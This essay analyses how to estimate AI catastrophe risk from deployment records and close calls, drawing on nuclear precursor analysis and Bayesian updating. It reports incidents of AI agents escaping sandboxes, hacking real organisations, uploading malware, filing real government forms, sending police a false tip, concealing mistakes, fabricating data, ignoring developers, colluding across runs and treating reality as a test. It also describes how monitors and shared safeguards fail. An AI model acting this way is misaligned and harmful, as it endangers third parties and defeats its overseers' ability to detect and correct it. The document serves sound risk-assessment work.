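This person's belief in the danger falls throughout, as Briggs would expect, but their fear of the next generation rises because they thought the danger lay somewhere among the ten generations and have now ruled out most of the others. Someone who began with only a 10% belief in the danger would, after five safe generations, put the chance that the next one is catastrophic at about 1%. Two people can therefore calculate correctly from the same record and still differ, with one more alarmed about the next release and the other hardly alarmed.

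A warning is empty if nothing could have counted against it. A forecaster who gave a particular model an even chance of causing a catastrophe should lose credibility if it doesn't. One who says only that some future model will be dangerous loses very little, because that prediction is hard to disprove, but for the same reason can't claim that each new model confirms it. The simplest remedy is to ask forecasters in advance how likely each generation of models is to cause a catastrophe.

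The other reason for confidence is that models are improving. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), the computer scientist Boaz Barak writes that more capable models have been better aligned on several measures, including compliance with their developers' specifications. Barak also sees no very significant scheming or collusion among models, so people can use some models to monitor others, which matters because humans can no longer reliably supervise everything themselves.

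But Barak thinks alignment is improving too slowly to keep up with the higher stakes of more capable models. Models can still be dishonest, they still exploit flaws in how their tasks are scored, and attackers can still manipulate them. If Barak is right, measured alignment and the danger can rise together, as in the lower rows of the table of 40 releases. The graphs are "fake" because they illustrate intuitions, so they can't settle how fast the danger is growing. Here they illustrate why a falling rate of misbehaviour isn't enough to show that the danger is falling. The danger also depends on how much harm a single instance could do and how many chances the model gets, and developers publish much less about these than about the rate.

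### Deployment history in Anthropic's risk reports

AI developers now make this kind of argument in writing. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, from February 2026, concludes that there is a "very low but not negligible" risk of the model Claude Opus 4.6 acting on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Part of the case rests on experience with earlier models. Anthropic argues that people had used them so widely, including for fairly high-stakes work, that warning signs would probably have appeared if any model had consistently pursued dangerous goals. No such signs appeared, and Anthropic considers Opus 4.6 similar enough to its predecessor, Opus 4.5, to expect the same of it.

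A record without warning signs is much better evidence that a model is harmless than a record without catastrophes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model with dangerous goals would have had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe by now and an 80% chance of showing a warning sign, and that a model without such goals would have done neither. The absence of a catastrophe then favours the harmless model by only 1.01 to 1, while the absence of warning signs favours it by 5 to 1.

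Anthropic says this is "not a fully general form of argument" and that it can't use it to declare all its future models safe. The argument works only because the earlier model had similar training and was not dramatically less capable, and because people inside and outside the company had searched hard for problems. Anthropic concedes that a model could in principle have dangerous goals and decide to do nothing noticeable for many months. Such a model would look exactly like a harmless one, so the ratio of 5 would fall to 1. Anthropic thinks this is very unlikely at current levels of capability, because it would expect to have seen less competent attempts first.

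METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed the case with access to the unredacted text. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the overall conclusion but not with the reasoning from one model to the next. It thinks the changes in scale and training were large enough that Opus 4.5's behaviour gives no strong assurance about Opus 4.6. If Anthropic wants to claim otherwise, METR would like to see evidence, such as earlier experiments in which changes of that size left a model's alignment much the same. Salako and colleagues demand the same of anyone who carries a record over to a new version. METR classed the issue as minor, meaning it was very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion.

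METR nevertheless relied on a clean record too. Its reviewers write that they would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks "without major incidents or dramatic new capability demonstrations". The two views are consistent because those weeks were a record of the model under review, not of its predecessor. Real use also usefully complemented Anthropic's tests, since METR's main worry was that the model might recognise a test and behave better during it. But a few weeks of use can provide little evidence about sabotage that would take months to do harm, such as a hidden flaw in safety research. METR had also noticed some mild misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, which made the reviewers think there might be more.

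Deployment played a smaller part in a second review. Anthropic's wider risk report of February 2026 also covered the risk of AI automating AI research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic judged the capabilities of Opus 4.6 mainly from a survey of 16 of its own staff, because the model had reached the top scores on most of the relevant tests. METR drew partly on its general impressions of what the model could do after its public release. This is a reasonable use of a short record, because new abilities often become apparent within weeks, while a rare catastrophe may take longer to occur.

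Anthropic's next such report, in August, covered events only up to 15 July 2026. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) says that a month's gap would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long. He also notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its authority to request an external review of the report.

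## Separating what failed in a close call from what held

Suppose one AI company has a year with no close calls, while at another an engineer catches ten escaped agents, each at the last minute. Neither company has an accident, so you have to look at the close calls to tell them apart. *The fair reward problem* (2019) calls it reductive to score events only by whether an accident followed.

Safety engineers do this by splitting the path to a catastrophe in two. A precursor is an event that begins a known path to an accident, whether or not the accident follows. An agent getting out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, is one example. The conditional failure chance is the probability that a precursor, once it has happened, goes on to become a catastrophe. If precursors happen $\lambda$ times a year on average and each has a conditional failure chance of $q$, then

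$$\text{expected catastrophes per year} = \lambda \times q$$

A close call moves our estimates of the two numbers in opposite directions. The escape is evidence that escapes are common, which raises the estimate of $\lambda$, and the harmless ending is evidence that escapes seldom end in catastrophe, which lowers the estimate of $q$. An engineer who says "this keeps happening" and a manager who says "we always catch it" may both be right, but neither claim shows whether the company is safer than they thought.

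### How nuclear regulators measure a close call

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has measured close calls at reactors since 1979, when the accident at Three Mile Island made the work urgent. It estimates how close each event came to core damage, in which the reactor's fuel overheats. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains the method. Power plants must report certain events by law, and in recent years screeners have read 100 to 200 reports annually and excluded about 85% of them from further analysis. For the rest, analysts use a mathematical model of the plant. They give the event that happened a probability of 1, mark the broken equipment as unavailable, and calculate the probability that enough of the remaining defences would also have failed, leading to core damage.

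The analysts still assign a chance of failure to the equipment that worked, even though they know it didn't fail. If they treated it as certain to work, they would conclude that no close call could have become an accident. That would repeat the mistake of the prisoner who takes his survival for granted when he works out how likely it was.

In February 1996, a transformer at the Catawba plant shorted out during a storm and cut the plant off from the electricity grid. Emergency diesel generators started, but a breaker failed to connect one of them to the equipment it was meant to power. Operators closed the breaker after 2 hours and 25 minutes. The NRC estimated the chance of core damage, given these failures, at 2 in 1,000.

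Events generally count as precursors if this chance is at least 1 in a million. The NRC calls a precursor "important" if the chance is at least 1 in 10,000 and "significant" if it is at least 1 in 1,000, so Catawba was significant. *The fair reward problem* states that "the higher the conditional probability of accident, the closer the near-miss".

The NRC also applies the word "precursor" to a weakness that lasted for some time without any emergency. In 1991, staff at the Shearon Harris plant found that broken valves and drain lines would have diverted much of the water from its high-pressure emergency cooling system. The system had been in this state for a whole refuelling cycle. No one was harmed because the system wasn't needed in that time, but the NRC calculated that the fault had added 6 in 1,000 to the probability of core damage, three times the figure for the storm at Catawba.

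Besides listing what failed and what held, a review should identify the safeguards that the event never tested. The NRC gives the example of a reactor that shuts down unexpectedly while every system it needs works as designed. One backup cooling system isn't needed, and twenty days later it fails a routine test. Engineers find that it would have been unavailable during the shutdown, so it deserves no credit for the harmless outcome. When an AI company reviews an escape, it should likewise ask which of its monitors the agent actually encountered.

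Sometimes the official safeguards fail and people improvise. After a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975, workers kept the reactor cool with spare parts from the warehouse and pumps and power supplies tested less thoroughly than the safety equipment. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* points out that no rule required the warehouse to stock those parts, and that a single mistake could have used up the little time the workers had. In 1982, the NRC estimated that another fire that disabled as much equipment would have a 39% chance of ending in core damage.

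These figures vary so widely that a simple count of close calls can mislead. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists 74 precursors at American reactors in the decade to 2024, the lowest ten-year total in the programme's history. Two of the 74 accounted for about 65% of the total risk. Preventing the other 72 would have removed 97% of the close calls but only about a third of the risk.

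The NRC found no statistically significant rise in precursors over the decade, and takes this as a sign that its oversight and the plants' own efforts remain effective. This is fairly weak evidence, because a real rise could go undetected with only 74 events. The NRC also tracks the total risk from precursors, which showed no trend either. But two events make up most of that total, so a real change in the danger could easily go unnoticed.

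### When a close call should raise the estimate of risk

Estimates based on precursors are most useful when there have been few accidents or none. *The performance of precursor-based estimators for rare event frequencies* (Bier and Yi, 1995) uses simulations to compare several ways of making these estimates. The version here uses Bayes' theorem and starts with a probability distribution for each of the two unknown numbers.

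The distribution for $q$ is Beta(1, 99). You can think of it as the opinion of somebody who has seen 100 precursors, one of which ended in catastrophe. Its average is 1%, which happens to be the chance the NRC gave to an event at the Davis-Besse plant in 1985, when the reactor lost its main supply of cooling water and operators then cut off the emergency supply by mistake.

The distribution for $\lambda$ is a Gamma distribution with two parameters, a number of precursors and a number of years. A company that thinks escapes are rare starts with Gamma(0.5, 5), as if it had seen half an escape in five years, while one that knows they are common starts with Gamma(50, 5), as if it had seen 50.

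Updating is simple, because you just add the new observations to the imaginary ones. If the distributions are Gamma($a$, $b$) and Beta($c$, $d$), and the company then has $k$ escapes in $t$ years, all harmless, its new estimate is

$$\frac{a+k}{b+t} \times \frac{c}{c+d+k}$$

The first company has one escape in the following year, and the second has ten.

| | Escapes thought rare | Escapes known to be common |
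|---|---|---|
| Escapes expected per year, before | 0.10 | 10 |
| Conditional failure chance, before | 1% | 1% |
| Expected catastrophes per year, before | 0.0010 | 0.100 |
| Harmless escapes during the year | 1 | 10 |
| Escapes expected per year, after | 0.25 | 10 |
| Conditional failure chance, after | 0.99% | 0.91% |
| Expected catastrophes per year, after | 0.0025 | 0.091 |

The first company's risk has risen to two and a half times its earlier level. It expected an escape about once in ten years and now expects one about every four, and it learned very little about how escapes end from a single harmless one. The second company had the ten escapes it expected, so it learned only that all ten ended harmlessly, which lowered its risk by about 9%.

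The second company has had the better news, but its risk is still about 37 times as high as the first company's. Its ten harmless escapes were reassuring compared with what it had feared, but a year without any would have been more reassuring. It would then have expected only 8.3 escapes a year from that point on, and its risk would have fallen further, to 0.083.

One more harmless escape multiplies the expected number of escapes by $(a+1)/a$ and the conditional failure chance by $(c+d)/(c+d+1)$, compared with the same year without it. The product is greater than 1 whenever $a$ is smaller than $c+d$. So the escape raises the overall estimate if your estimate of how often escapes happen is based on fewer precursors than your estimate of how they end. This is true of both companies, since 0.5 and 50 are both less than 100.

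Two people can therefore start with the same estimate of the risk and move it in opposite directions after the same event. Suppose two engineers both expect one escape every ten years and put the conditional failure chance at 1%, which gives a yearly risk of 0.0010. The first engineer uses the rare-escape distributions above. The second has much firmer views about how often escapes happen, Gamma(5, 50), and much vaguer ones about how they end, Beta(0.01, 0.99). The Beta distribution describes someone who thinks that escapes are almost certainly harmless but that there is a small chance they are extremely dangerous. After one harmless escape in a year, the first engineer's estimate rises to 0.0025 and the second's falls to 0.0006.

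To settle the matter, they would have to discuss why one was so sure about the frequency and the other about the outcome, which the single figure of 0.0010 doesn't show. A company's internal note before a risky test should therefore include both estimates and how much evidence supports each.

### Dividing the credit for a harmless ending

The conditional failure chance can be low for several reasons, and only some of them will last. Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, describes reports from skilled pilots who almost lost control in the turbulent air behind a Boeing 757, even though they were following at the prescribed distance. The distance, which was the official safeguard, had failed, and the pilots' skill had held. Anyone who looked only at the safe landings could have concluded that the distance was sufficient. The reports never reached the right officials at the Federal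 Aviation Administration, and nobody took corrective action until such turbulence had caused several accidents.

Suppose that an agent escapes and no harm follows. There are three possible explanations:

- **Strong safeguards.** The company's defences would nearly always stop an agent like this one.
- **A weak threat.** The defences are poor, but the agent was unlikely to do serious harm anyway.
- **Luck.** The defences are poor and the agent was dangerous, but this time it did no harm.

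Before the escape, the company gives these explanations probabilities of 30%, 30% and 40%. It puts the chance of a harmless ending at 99% if the safeguards are strong, 99% if the threat is weak, and 50% if everything depends on luck. After the harmless ending, Bayes' theorem gives the probability of strong safeguards as

$$\frac{0.30 \times 0.99}{0.30 \times 0.99 + 0.30 \times 0.99 + 0.40 \times 0.5} \approx 0.37$$

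The company then learns that its safeguards missed the escape completely and that someone outside the company caught it. Strong safeguards would seldom leave an outsider anything to catch. The company therefore estimates that, given a harmless ending, this discovery had a 5% chance if the safeguards are strong and a 50% chance under each of the other two explanations.

| Explanation | Before the escape | After the harmless ending | After learning that an outsider caught it |
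|---|---|---|---|
| Strong safeguards | 30% | 37% | 6% |
| Weak threat | 30% | 37% | 56% |
| Luck | 40% | 25% | 38% |

The harmless ending alone raised the probability of strong safeguards only slightly, and it raised the probability of a weak threat by the same amount. Survival doesn't help us choose between two explanations that both predict it. One fact about how the escape ended had a much larger effect, in the opposite direction.

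The difference between strong safeguards and a weak threat matters when the threat changes. Suppose the company's next model is so capable that an escape can't be a weak threat. If the safeguards are poor, an escape by this model has a 50% chance of ending harmlessly. Before the first escape, the company would have estimated about a 65% chance that an escape by the new model would end harmlessly. The harmless ending of the first escape raises that estimate to 68%, and the discovery about the outsider lowers it to 53%, below the original estimate.

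The result again depends on the starting probabilities. If a company had been 80% sure that its safeguards were strong, with the remaining 20% split equally between the other explanations, the same two pieces of news should lower its confidence to 35%. It could still reasonably call the miss a rare failure of a good system, but it would need strong evidence from before the escape to justify starting at 80%.

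Perhaps the outside firm should count as a safeguard. If it watches its network around the clock and would probably catch the next agent too, its monitoring lowers the conditional chance of failure. But the company should give that monitoring a separate probability, because the company can't maintain another firm's defences and the next agent may end up on the network of a firm that has none.

The three explanations also overlap in practice, since a company can have good safeguards and face a weak threat at the same time. A fuller calculation would give each combination its own probability but treat the evidence in the same way.

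### Safeguards that share a weakness

Companies often defend a risky test by pointing to several layers of protection. Suppose a sandbox and a monitor each fail to stop a dangerous agent one time in ten. If the failures are independent, both will fail one time in 100, and a third safeguard of the same quality would reduce that to one in 1,000.

Now suppose that half of those failures have a common cause. In 5% of cases, the agent defeats every safeguard at once, perhaps by stealing a password they all rely on. In the remaining cases, the safeguards fail independently, just often enough that each still fails one time in ten overall.

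| Number of safeguards | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, with the shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% |

With the shared weakness, the third safeguard is almost useless, and adding more safeguards could never reduce the chance below 5%. The company can't discover this by testing each safeguard separately, because each one fails 10% of the time in both columns.

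The shared weakness also changes how close a close call was. In a case where the sandbox failed but the monitor caught the agent, the monitor would have had a 10% chance of failing too if the two were independent. With the shared weakness, it had a 53% chance, because the sandbox's failure was a sign that the agent had the password. An analyst who multiplied the two failure rates would have underestimated the chance of both failing by a factor of about five.

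The monitor's success is some evidence that it doesn't share a weakness with the sandbox. If the company had thought it equally likely that the two shared a weakness or failed independently, the success would raise the probability of independence from 50% to about 66%. There would still be a 25% chance that the monitor will fail the next time the sandbox does, two and a half times the failure rate the company measured when it tested the monitor alone.

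Safeguards can also fail together without a common cause, when their failures happen to overlap in time. The NRC looks for these overlaps, which it calls windowed events. In one of its examples, an emergency generator fails its monthly test, and engineers conclude that it had not worked since the previous test. For five days of that month, a second generator had been out of service for maintenance. Each report on its own implies that the plant still had one working generator, so someone has to compare the dates to notice that it may have had none for those five days. An AI company can make the same check by comparing the dates when its monitoring was down with the dates of its riskiest tests.

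In a history of the NRC's programme, Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, shows how much linked failures can matter. From 169 precursors between 1969 and 1979, analysts estimated that a reactor would suffer severe core damage about 2.3 times in 1,000 years of operation. For 1980 and 1981 they found 58 more, so precursors had certainly not become rarer, but the estimate was about 14 times lower. Sattison gives three reasons: some systems had become more reliable, plants had added protective features, and the failures within each precursor were less closely linked. The danger had fallen almost entirely because the conditional failure chance had. (Analysts used the same selection criteria and methods for both periods. They changed them so much later that Sattison warns against reading overall trends from the programme's reports.)

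AI safeguards can share weaknesses in many ways. If a company uses one model to monitor another and trained both on similar data, the same disguise may fool both. A human reviewer who sees only the monitor's summary will miss whatever the monitor missed. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* warns that human review can be a formality when reviewers lack the time, evidence or authority to intervene, and recommends independent ways of verifying high-risk actions. It also notes that improving one layer can weaken another. For example, letting a model look up documents may make its answers more accurate, but the documents can contain hostile instructions that take control of the model.

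Tamuz notes that redundant protection can obscure signs of danger. If a monitor catches every agent that leaves the sandbox but nobody records the catches, the company may not find out that its sandbox has stopped working until the monitor fails too.

### Estimating the conditional failure chance for AI

The NRC can calculate a chance of 2 in 1,000 because it has a detailed model of each plant, with failure rates for the pumps and valves. *The fair reward problem* points out that most other industries have nothing so mature. AI developers don't either, and nobody has figures for how often an escaped agent decides to look for a password or finds a useful one.

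Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, adapt the formula to AI by multiplying the chance that the system fails, the chance that a failure leads to harm, and the average severity of the harm. They argue that companies invest too much in reducing the first factor by improving their models and too little in reducing the second by improving oversight. The formula helps clarify this choice, but their main example shows how easily someone can fill it with unreliable numbers.

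In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed software that reactivated old code, and it lost $440 million in 45 minutes. Srivastava and Sah set the loss equal to the chance of failure times 0.9 times a maximum exposure of $500 million, and conclude that the installation had a 98% chance of failing. But the formula needs the average loss, and they used the actual loss, whose size doesn't show how likely the failure was. If the chance of failure had been only 1 in 1,000, the firm would still have lost $440 million when the installation failed.

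They also assume that harm is certain once a system carries out a faulty action. The chance of harm is then the chance that nobody stops the action, which a company can measure by timing its alarms and its off switch. This assumption is reasonable for a faulty order to buy shares, but many escapes by an AI agent would end harmlessly even if nobody stopped them, either because the agent posed little threat or because of luck. The assumption leaves out both.

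A company could measure part of the conditional failure chance with drills, by releasing an agent into a decoy network that looks real and counting how often the company's monitors notice. By the rule of three, 30 drills without a miss would exclude a miss rate above about 10%, with 95% confidence. That result is modest, but it concerns the safeguards alone, while the outcome of a real escape also depends on the agent's intentions and on luck. The drills would still provide little evidence about an agent that behaves differently because it recognises the decoy.

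Multiplying the two estimates can also understate the risk if the same thing raises both. A more capable model may escape more often and be harder to catch. Suppose a company doesn't know which of two kinds of model it has. One would escape 5 times a year with a conditional failure chance of 0.1%, and the other 15 times a year with a chance of 1.9%. If both are equally likely, the averages are 10 escapes and 1%, which multiply to 0.100 catastrophes a year. The correct figure is the average of 0.005 and 0.285, which is 0.145. The two worked updates above don't account for this possibility because they treat $\lambda$ and $q$ as independent.

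Before doing any of these calculations, the company has to decide which events are precursors. Youngblood and Duffey, in *Learning from Trending, Precursor Analysis, and System Failures*, write that there is currently no satisfactory theory of how to pick precursors out of large amounts of operating data. The NRC manages without one, but it has decades of practice and at most a few hundred reports a year. According to Mills, AI companies have tens of thousands of incidents to sort through.

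The most informative close calls may be those that fit none of the known paths. *An Accident Precursor Analysis Process Tailored for NASA Space Systems* treats discrepancies between the risk models and what goes wrong as the leading sign of an underappreciated risk. Sattison likewise writes that if analysts can't place a noteworthy event on their models, the models may be inadequate. An agent might leave its sandbox by a route nobody had listed, do nothing harmful and stop. The company's estimate of $q$ covered only the routes it knew about, so it shouldn't count this as another harmless escape and lower $q$ slightly.

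## Finding the close calls that were not seen or reported

Suppose an AI company's log for the year lists ten escaped agents, all caught by its monitor. An escape that the monitor missed probably wouldn't be in the log, so the company would have the same log if 40 agents had escaped and the monitor had caught only ten. The company would then be underestimating the number of escapes by a factor of four, and it would be wrong about what had kept it safe. Nobody stopped the other 30 agents, so they did no harm either because they posed little threat or because the company was lucky.

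The public can learn from a close call only if somebody detects that something happened, recognises it as a close call, records it and discloses it. Suppose a company's staff detect half of its close calls, recognise half of those they detect, record 80% of those they recognise and publish half of those they record. The public will then learn of only one in ten of the company's close calls.

The filters matter most when the public hears of nothing at all. Let $\lambda$ be the average number of serious events per period, $d$ the chance that you would hear about any one of them, and $n$ the number of periods. The chance of hearing about none is $e^{-\lambda d n}$, and the usual 95% bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

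$$\lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n d} \approx \frac{3}{n d}$$

If you have heard of no serious events in 20 periods, the 95% upper bound on their rate is 0.15 per period if you hear about every event, and 1.5 if you hear about one in ten. At a rate of 1.5, about 30 serious events would have happened in that time, and you would still have a 5% chance of hearing about none of them.

A catastrophe would be hard to miss, so the earlier bounds on the risk of catastrophe per release need little correction. The filters mostly hide escapes and break-ins that ended quietly, and people use those events to judge safeguards.

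### Incidents that nobody noticed

Anthropic tests its models' hacking skills with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July 2026, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its test runs for cases in which a model had reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but somebody had misconfigured the test environment and left the connection open.

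The earliest of these incidents happened in April. Anthropic hadn't noticed any of them, and neither had Irregular, the outside firm whose test environment it was using, or the two victims Anthropic managed to reach. Until late July, everyone involved would have said these tests had a clean record.

In a later assessment, Anthropic says its search missed a set of transcripts, which staff came across in August while assembling files for METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth break-in, from January, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. In February, before discovering that break-in, Anthropic had published its report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. The report relied partly on the absence of warning signs from earlier models.

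The January break-in might not have changed that report's conclusion. It happened during a test, and Anthropic found no evidence in any of the four incidents that a model had goals beyond its assigned task, although it has examined the January one only briefly. But an absence of known warning signs is weaker evidence that a model is harmless if nobody has looked hard for them. The earlier ratio of 5 to 1 in favour of a harmless model assumed that people would notice every sign. If they notice only half, the ratio falls to about 1.7 to 1.

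Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

That result is reassuring, but four incidents are too few to test a search properly. A search that catches only 47% of such incidents would have a 5% chance of catching all four, so Anthropic can rule out only catch rates below 47% with 95% confidence. The four may also have been unusually easy to find, because the people who designed the wider search already knew what these incidents looked like.

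A company can better estimate how many incidents it has missed by having two teams search separately. Suppose the first team finds 12 incidents, the second finds 10, and six are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's incidents, so it probably finds about half of all incidents, which puts the total at about 20. Together the teams have found 16, so about four are still missing. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. The method gives too low a total if both teams tend to miss the same kinds of incidents, because their lists will then overlap more.

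Anthropic found such a blind spot in its own monitoring. Some of its monitors read a model's chain of thought, the text in which the model reasons before it acts. Anthropic tested new chain-of-thought monitors on the incidents and found that they would have missed the one it considers most worrying, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public repository of Python code. Fifteen real systems installed the software, and the model used stolen passwords from one of them to get into a security company's database. Throughout the run, the model wrote that it was in a simulation, which misled the monitor. Anthropic's newer live monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably caught such behaviour.

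In October, Anthropic disclosed another set of incidents that had gone unnoticed for months. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a test in which a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The practice copy wouldn't load, so the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted that. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that the model filed one visa application in May and 19 more in August, and that Anthropic didn't discover them until late September. The department processed none of the 20. If Anthropic had noticed the application in May, it could have corrected the problem before the model filed the other 19.

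Another Claude model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) quotes the model as writing, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area." According to Hoefer, the model sent the tip in July, and Anthropic detected it in late September and contacted the police in early October.

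Companies often depend on people to find what their monitors miss. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Outside testers find some too. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol while testing them, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

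### Incidents that people misunderstood

People can also detect an event but misjudge what kind it was. In July, Anthropic described its first three incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had apparently believed their targets were part of the exercise. Anthropic has since withdrawn much of this assessment. It now thinks the models were reckless and their reasoning was biased towards treating the real internet as a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was real. It also says it should have been more careful about inferring what Claude believed from what Claude wrote.

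In the July account, the newest of the three models stopped its attack once it realised that its target was real, and Anthropic took this as a reason for cautious optimism. When Anthropic later re-ran the model from points in the same transcript, it carried on with the attack in most of the new runs, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

An AI company that still has the model and the transcript can roughly replay a close call many times to estimate how likely it was to end in failure once it had got that far. This is an advantage over other industries, which have to calculate that chance from a model of their equipment. After a near miss in surgery, for example, a hospital can't repeat the operation a hundred times with the same patient to see how often a nurse notices the wrong wristband. But the AI company first has to suspect that a harmless outcome needs checking.

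### Models that recognise tests

Serious events are rare in real use, and a company can try to make up for this by running thousands of tests before it releases a model. But a test that finds no problem is good evidence only if the model would have behaved the same way outside the test.

Suppose a sound model never misbehaves, while a flawed one misbehaves in half of the tests that it doesn't recognise as tests and in none of those that it does. If the flawed model never recognises a test, it has a 50% chance of a clean result, so one clean test favours soundness by a ratio of 2. Now suppose it recognises nine tests in ten. Its chance of a clean result is

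$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.95$$

and the ratio is 1 divided by 0.95, or about 1.05. Somebody who started with even odds would move from 50% to 51%.

If the flawed model has an independent 90% chance of recognising each test, the company can make up for this by running more tests. It needs 14 clean results to reach a ratio of 2. But tests from the same team may share a giveaway. If there is a 90% chance that the flawed model can recognise all of them and a 10% chance that it can recognise none, the ratio cannot rise above 1.11, however many tests the company runs.

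Anthropic's models made the opposite mistake, taking the real world for a test. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that uploading the software would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year as 2026. Anthropic later edited the transcript to make it clearer that the environment was real, and re-ran the model. The model became more likely to acknowledge that it might do real harm, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous.

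These incidents suggest that developers shouldn't excuse misbehaviour in a test even when the model says it knows that nothing is real, because a model that behaves recklessly whenever it thinks it is in a simulation will do real damage when it mistakes a real situation for a simulated one.

The same problem complicates the evidence that newer models are better. Anthropic built simulated versions of the incidents. In one, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. In a replica of the PyPI incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated. They might behave much better on the real internet, or they might persuade themselves that it was a simulation, as Mythos 5 did. Anthropic is cautious about how far the result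 applies outside the simulation.

A developer can't settle the matter by asking the model. Mythos 5 more readily admitted that its actions could have done harm when Anthropic told it that no outsider would see its answers. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that reinforcement learning (training by reward) gives models an incentive to mislead testers and incident investigators, and that scientists have no reliable way to minimise this. If they are right, a developer has to infer the recognition rate from what models do, and should treat any figure as rough.

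### What the 2026 counts measure

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. METR chose 18 of them from its own tests, where it had found more than 100 solutions it judged to be cheating. Another 24 came from public documents, and companies shared the last two anonymously. METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour.

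Of the 24 public cases, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes about new models, and three came from an OpenAI blog post. Using the list to rank companies would mostly rank them by how much they publish. Suppose one company has 10 incidents and publishes 9 of them, while another has 40 and publishes 4. The first would look more than twice as dangerous, although it had a quarter as many incidents.

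None of the 44 agents took effective steps to disable a monitor or erase the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all of them. That is true of these 44, but an agent that did erase the evidence would be much less likely to appear on the list. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to catch or report.

The largest count is the tens of thousands of incidents that Mills reported in September. It includes misbehaviour that the companies deliberately provoked, and failed attempts as well as successful ones. Mills also reports that the companies carry out at least hundreds of thousands of test runs. The incident rate depends heavily on the exact total, since 20,000 incidents would be 5% of 400,000 runs but 0.5% of 4 million. In one set of experiments, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5%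 of runs, but those experiments gave it a task it couldn't complete any other way.

On 16 September, OpenAI published a much smaller set of six reports, with more detail on each. Fried and Sabin describe them:

- An unreleased model wrote instructions to itself, including directions to ignore messages from its developer, into the summaries that it used to keep track of its work.
- During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, models tried to conceal mistakes and invented missing historical data.
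- A model searched public code for other people's access keys, and made up earnings figures when it couldn't find the real ones.
- Models uploaded data and an image to public file-hosting services without asking the user.
- Models in supposedly separate training runs used an internal OpenAI repository to exchange requests and answers.
- Agents working together put a workbook on public hosting services, although their instructions were to use only local files.

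These six reports cover more than six events. OpenAI found 27 altered summaries in the first case, and the uploads in the fourth happened on two occasions, in October and January. Whether a recurring failure should count as one incident or many is an open problem, according to Sidhu and colleagues. Anthropic counted four runs that attacked the same company as a single incident, and the visa applications could reasonably count as one incident or as 20. Comparing OpenAI's six with METR's 44, or either with the tens of thousands, would therefore be misleading.

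OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes all six incidents as behaviour that the company had observed in the previous six months, while Fried and Sabin date the earliest to October. If both are right, OpenAI took at least four months to notice the earliest incident.

Changes in a count over time are also hard to interpret. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out that a raw count depends on how readily people report incidents, how much they use AI, and how often each use does harm. They recommend comparing trends, since a bias that stays the same will distort two years about equally. But the bias changed in 2026, because the Hugging Face breach led other companies to search their own records. Suppose the number of close calls fell from 200 in one quarter to 100 in the next, while better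 searching raised the share that became public from 5% to 50%. The published count would rise from 10 to 50 even though the number of close calls had halved. The wave of disclosures between July and October is therefore weak evidence that models were getting worse, and a drop in disclosures now would be equally weak evidence of improvement.

Counting harmed people instead of reports can create a different problem, because one company's decision to publish a figure can change the total by thousands. Mengesha and colleagues searched a public database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found two matching reports for 2024, covering two cases, and 12 for 2025, covering between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. A few of the 2025 reports each described many cases, and one of these drew on a statement by OpenAI about its own users.

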